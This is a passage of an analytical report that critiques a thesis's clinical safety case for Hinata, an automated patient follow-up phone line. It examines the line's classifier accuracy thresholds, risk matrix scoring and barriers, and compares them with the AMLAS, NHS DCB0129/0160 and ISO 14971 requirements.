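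The thresholds were agreed with stakeholders during work on the safety case, informed by internal statistical analysis, and the technical interviewee later confirmed them. The thesis includes neither that analysis nor the model's scores, so a reader can't tell whether 90% reflects what patients need or what the model could already do. Aftab set a higher threshold for the prototype that calculates insulin doses, requiring an F1 score of 95% for extracting the patient's weight and trimester.

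Some of the evidence in the diagram also doesn't match the requirement above it. The diagram uses an F1 score as evidence of overall accuracy, although the two can differ widely when some intents are rare. The goal for out-of-scope utterances is "90 percent confidence", but the requirement is for accuracy, and a model can be wrong even when it is 90% confident.

The evidence for recall is a cross-validation score. In cross-validation, a team divides its data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until it has tested every part. This makes good use of scarce data, but the test utterances come from the same collection as the training utterances, so they have the same gaps.

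Aftab also set six requirements for the training data:

- It contains no ambiguous or near-duplicate examples.
- Each symptom intent has at least 20 distinct utterances, as does the intent for the patient's agreement.
- The out-of-scope intent has at least 20 examples.
- Intents that extract values include real patients' words.
- No intent makes up less than 10% of the cataract data.
- The team retrains the model on new, consented data at least quarterly, or when live accuracy drops by more than 3%.

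The out-of-scope minimum looks much too small. Twenty utterances may cover the common ways of reporting a red eye, but out-of-scope speech includes everything else a patient might say. Twenty utterances are also too few to estimate recall precisely. If the system correctly classifies 18 of a symptom's 20 utterances in cross-validation, its recall for that symptom is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. Aftab explains that the minimums date from the start of Hinata's development and that the team added examples as the system matured.

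The thesis doesn't mention that the 10% rule limits the system to ten intents, since each must hold at least a tenth of the data. A team couldn't add an eleventh for a newly discovered complication without breaking the rule. Removing ambiguous examples from the test data as well as the training data can also make the test results misleading, because patients will still give ambiguous answers.

### Barriers and confidence arguments

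The argument about under-referral divides the hazard among four functions: recognition, understanding, decision making and response generation. The thesis fully develops only the understanding branch. It covers recognition with a box that refers to a separate module, although a misheard word can cause under-referral even when the classifier is perfect.

Hinata's barriers against under-referral include confirming key symptoms during the call, reading a summary back to the patient, and using a fallback when the model's confidence is low. Two reviewers can also compare the system's interpretation with the transcript and, if the patient has consented, with the recording.

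The workshops treated human review as mandatory, but reviewers check a call only when the software is uncertain or when routine sampling selects it. No reviewer sees a confident classifier error in a call that isn't sampled. The workshops also called the barriers independent, although several of them can all fail if the recogniser misses the patient's words.

The likelihood rating has a related problem. The group rated under-referral as unlikely because of the barriers, so the rating relies on the very claim the safety case has to prove, that the barriers control under-referral. A hazard log can avoid this by recording one rating without the barriers and another with them, along with the evidence for the difference.

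Four system requirements follow from the analysis: a way for patients to confirm or correct answers, a fallback for low confidence, a screen that shows supervisors the transcript and its interpretation, and clear replies. Aftab links each requirement to the hazards it controls, but links none to over-referral, although the top-level argument is that all four hazards are under control. The log lists a supervisor's delay as the cause of late referral, but the requirements linked to that hazard are the fallback and the clear replies, which would not make a supervisor act sooner. Aftab recommends a warning for overdue entries but doesn't include it in the four requirements.

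A safety case can also include confidence arguments, which give reasons to trust the main argument. In GSN, they are attached at marked places called assurance claim points. Aftab gives two for under-referral. The first cites the literature and clinicians to support the claim that the list of five symptoms is complete. This is useful because no accuracy test would reveal a symptom that Hinata never asks about. The second is that arguing component by component is justified because the components form a sequence with safeguards at each stage, which mostly restates the strategy.

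Neither argument covers the recall score, which matters most for under-referral. A confidence argument for that score would include how many utterances the team tested, where they came from and who labelled them.

### Checking the ratings

Hazard logs often use a risk matrix to turn likelihood and severity into a score. The thesis uses this NHS matrix.

| Severity | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
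|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Aftab instead multiplied numbers for severity and likelihood, which gave 4 × 2 = 8 for under-referral and 2 × 2 = 4 for over-referral. In the matrix, a major hazard with low likelihood scores 3 and a minor one scores 1, and no cell contains an 8. Minor is also the lowest of the five severity levels, so even under multiplication its severity number should be 1 rather than 2.

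The mistake doesn't change Aftab's priorities. Aftab calls under-referral "undesirable" and over-referral "acceptable", which are the matrix's descriptions of scores 3 and 1. But the wrong numbers could mislead a hospital that combined this log with others. In the matrix, a score of 4 means the hospital must eliminate or control the risk, so over-referral would look more urgent than any hazard another team had correctly scored as 3.

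The matrix is also coarse, since a major hazard scores 3 at either low or medium likelihood and 4 at high. The workshops gave no frequency for "low", so nobody can compare it with an audit of real calls. Defining it as a frequency, such as "fewer than 1 patient in 2,000", would let later data prove the rating wrong.

To evaluate the safety case, Aftab interviewed a technical stakeholder who had helped design Hinata, for about 40 minutes, and two clinical stakeholders who knew the follow-up pathway, together for about 30 minutes. The interviewees found the four hazards realistic. One of the clinical stakeholders, a medical director, said the safety case provides a "governance wrapper". The technical stakeholder said it forced people to think in a structured way, and also pointed out that trusting only answers with more than 95% confidence does not provide any guarantee.

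These interviews are stronger evidence for the method's usefulness than for Hinata's safety. Aftab planned to ask the clinicians whether the case convinced them that Hinata was acceptably safe, but the thesis quotes no direct answer. People who helped build a system or its pathway can spot practical mistakes, but they may share the assumptions behind it.

Aftab finds "strong support" for all four of the study's propositions but is more cautious in its limitations section. There it calls the interview themes indicative, notes that no patients helped identify failures or review the safety case, and says that a fuller picture would need a long study of live use. The cautious reading is right because the study had only three interviewees.

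### A claim left open

An undeveloped goal lets authors admit that they lack evidence for a claim. In the insulin prototype's safety case, Aftab uses one for the claim that the model manages its own uncertainty. The prototype lacks the uncertainty measure that Aftab built for the symptom classifier, so it could still accept a confidently wrong weight.

Aftab defines "acceptably safe" as having reduced every high-priority risk to a tolerable level, and a wrong insulin dose is the only hazard in the log rated catastrophic. Until someone supplies the evidence missing for the open goal, the case does not establish its top claim. Aftab describes it as partially satisfied and uses the gap to justify further research. That is reasonable for a prototype, but a hospital should treat the gap as a reason not to use the software yet.

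### What AMLAS requires

The most detailed guidance for learned components is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is the first version, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version. AMLAS has six stages, each with a GSN pattern for developers to fill in.

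| Stage | What a team would do for the follow-up line |
|---|---|
| Scope | State what the classifier does, for whom, and which hazards it can cause |
| Requirements | Turn the hazards into limits on errors, including errors in noise or with unfamiliar accents |
| Data | Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| Learning | Record why the team chose this model and these settings |
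| Verification | Test the model on data kept away from its developers |
| Deployment | Test it inside the working system and monitor it in use |

Paterson and colleagues show how to derive a limit from a hazard, using a car that must recognise stop signs. They start from the number of signs that a careful driver might miss in 1,000 miles, then allow for the many video frames in which the car sees each sign. The resulting requirement is that the software correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The figure is only an illustration, but unlike Hinata's 90%, it has a derivation that critics can challenge. A caller may mention a symptom only once, so a phone line has fewer chances to detect it than the car has to detect a sign, and may need a stricter limit for each utterance.

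AMLAS also requires the people who gather verification data to look for realistic inputs that are likely to cause trouble. For a phone line, these would include hints, interruptions and quiet voices. Hinata's data requirements use the same four properties as AMLAS, but its cross-validated recall score would not meet the AMLAS requirement that verification be independent of development.

AMLAS mainly covers traditional machine learning, not LLMs. A hospital that rents an LLM as its intent classifier can't inspect the training data, so it can't complete the data stage as written and would have to rely more on independent tests and monitoring. Paterson and colleagues list open questions, including how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to monitor whether old evidence still holds.

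### What the NHS standards require

In England, two standards require the documents in which such an argument would appear. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 to the organisations that use them. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions are 4.2 and 3.2, both from 2018. A manufacturer must manage clinical risk in proportion to the danger, appoint a clinical safety officer and keep safety documents, including a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. *Clinical Safety*, NHS England's requirements for suppliers, says the log must follow each hazard from detection to monitoring and show when entries changed.

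Neither standard sets a recall target for an intent classifier. The manufacturer has to treat misclassification as a cause of hazards and show how it controls those hazards. Its safety case can't settle the risk at a particular hospital, which may have more callers with unfamiliar accents or fewer nurses to answer alarms, so the hospital then has to assess the risk in its own setting.

NHS England calls both standards mandatory, although the law still only requires health and care bodies to "have regard to" them. Changes to the law now allow future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers. NHS England acknowledges that the current standards do not adequately address AI. Participants in 11 focus groups in 2025 also asked for stronger monitoring after a system goes live. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date of the consultation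 on revising both standards.

### What ISO 14971 requires

A phone line that counts as a medical device also falls under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, last revised in 2019. Manufacturers must consider safe design first, then protective measures, then information for users. The fixed library is part of the design, a read-back is a protective measure, and a notice that the line can't handle emergencies is information for users. Manufacturers must then judge the risk that remains from each hazard, weigh the overall residual risk against the device's benefits, and tell users about any significant residual risks.

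In June 2026, ISO published a machine learning companion to the standard, TS 24971-2, *Medical devices* (2026), which adds guidance without changing the requirements. Under the final draft, ISO's *Medical devices* (August 2025), the manufacturer should estimate risk from severity alone if nobody can estimate the probability of harm. For the follow-up line, this could apply to missed suicidal statements, since the hospital seldom learns what happened afterwards. Workshop participants could not then make the hazard look small by guessing that harm is unlikely.

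The published specification excludes devices that use LLMs or generative AI. A fixed-output system with an LLM as its classifier is hard to classify under this rule, because it uses an LLM but generates no text for patients. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) describes the boundary as unclear for LLMs with constrained outputs and says that manufacturers will have to decide where it lies and justify their decision. NSF adds that the specification identifies concerns but rarely explains how to measure them. Manufacturers outside the specification's scope could still sensibly follow its advice on monitoring and updates, since a rented LLM can change too.

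### When to revise the safety case

A safety case describes one version of a system in one setting. Gillian Merron, the patient safety minister, wrote in a 2024 letter that the NHS standards cover the whole life of a technology, "including version upgrades" (quoted in Digital Health News, *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review*). Paterson and colleagues likewise apply the deployment stage of AMLAS to every update of a learned component. On the follow-up line, a version upgrade or an update to a learned component should reopen the safety case.

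| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Retrained intent classifier | Errors on every critical intent, confidence thresholds, and whether the barriers catch the new model's errors |
| New speech recogniser | Errors in the transcript and in every component that reads it |
| Added or reworded message | Each situation and sequence in which patients could hear it, and how they answer it |
| New intent | Utterances that used to go to neighbouring intents |
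| New group of patients | The context of the whole argument |
| Fewer nurses at weekends | Whether anyone acts on alarms in time |
| An incident, or an audit above the limit | The claim it contradicts and the hazard's rating |

Aftab divides Hinata's safety case into modules so that the team can update one part without rebuilding the rest. This suits a model that the team retrains at least four times a year. But a change in one module can undermine the evidence in another. For example, the classifier's recall was measured on transcripts from the old recogniser. If a new recogniser writes numbers or hesitations differently, the classifier may make new errors even though it has not changed.

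Real use can also reveal hazards that the original analysis missed. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer. In use, it could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team had not foreseen this hazard and went back to its hazard analysis.

An update can make things worse, so ISO suggests in its draft that manufacturers plan and rehearse returning to an earlier version. On a fixed-output line, they have to roll back the classifier, routing rules and message library together. An old classifier can't produce a label added last week, so patients would never receive the messages that depend on it.

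The trigger for a revision also has to be sensitive to rare events. Hinata's team retrains when live accuracy drops by more than 3%. Suppose that 1% of utterances on a line report flashing lights and the classifier's recall for them falls from 90% to zero. Overall accuracy would drop by only 0.9 percentage points, too little to trigger retraining. Each critical intent needs its own limit, and staff need to label enough real examples of that intent to notice when the model crosses it.
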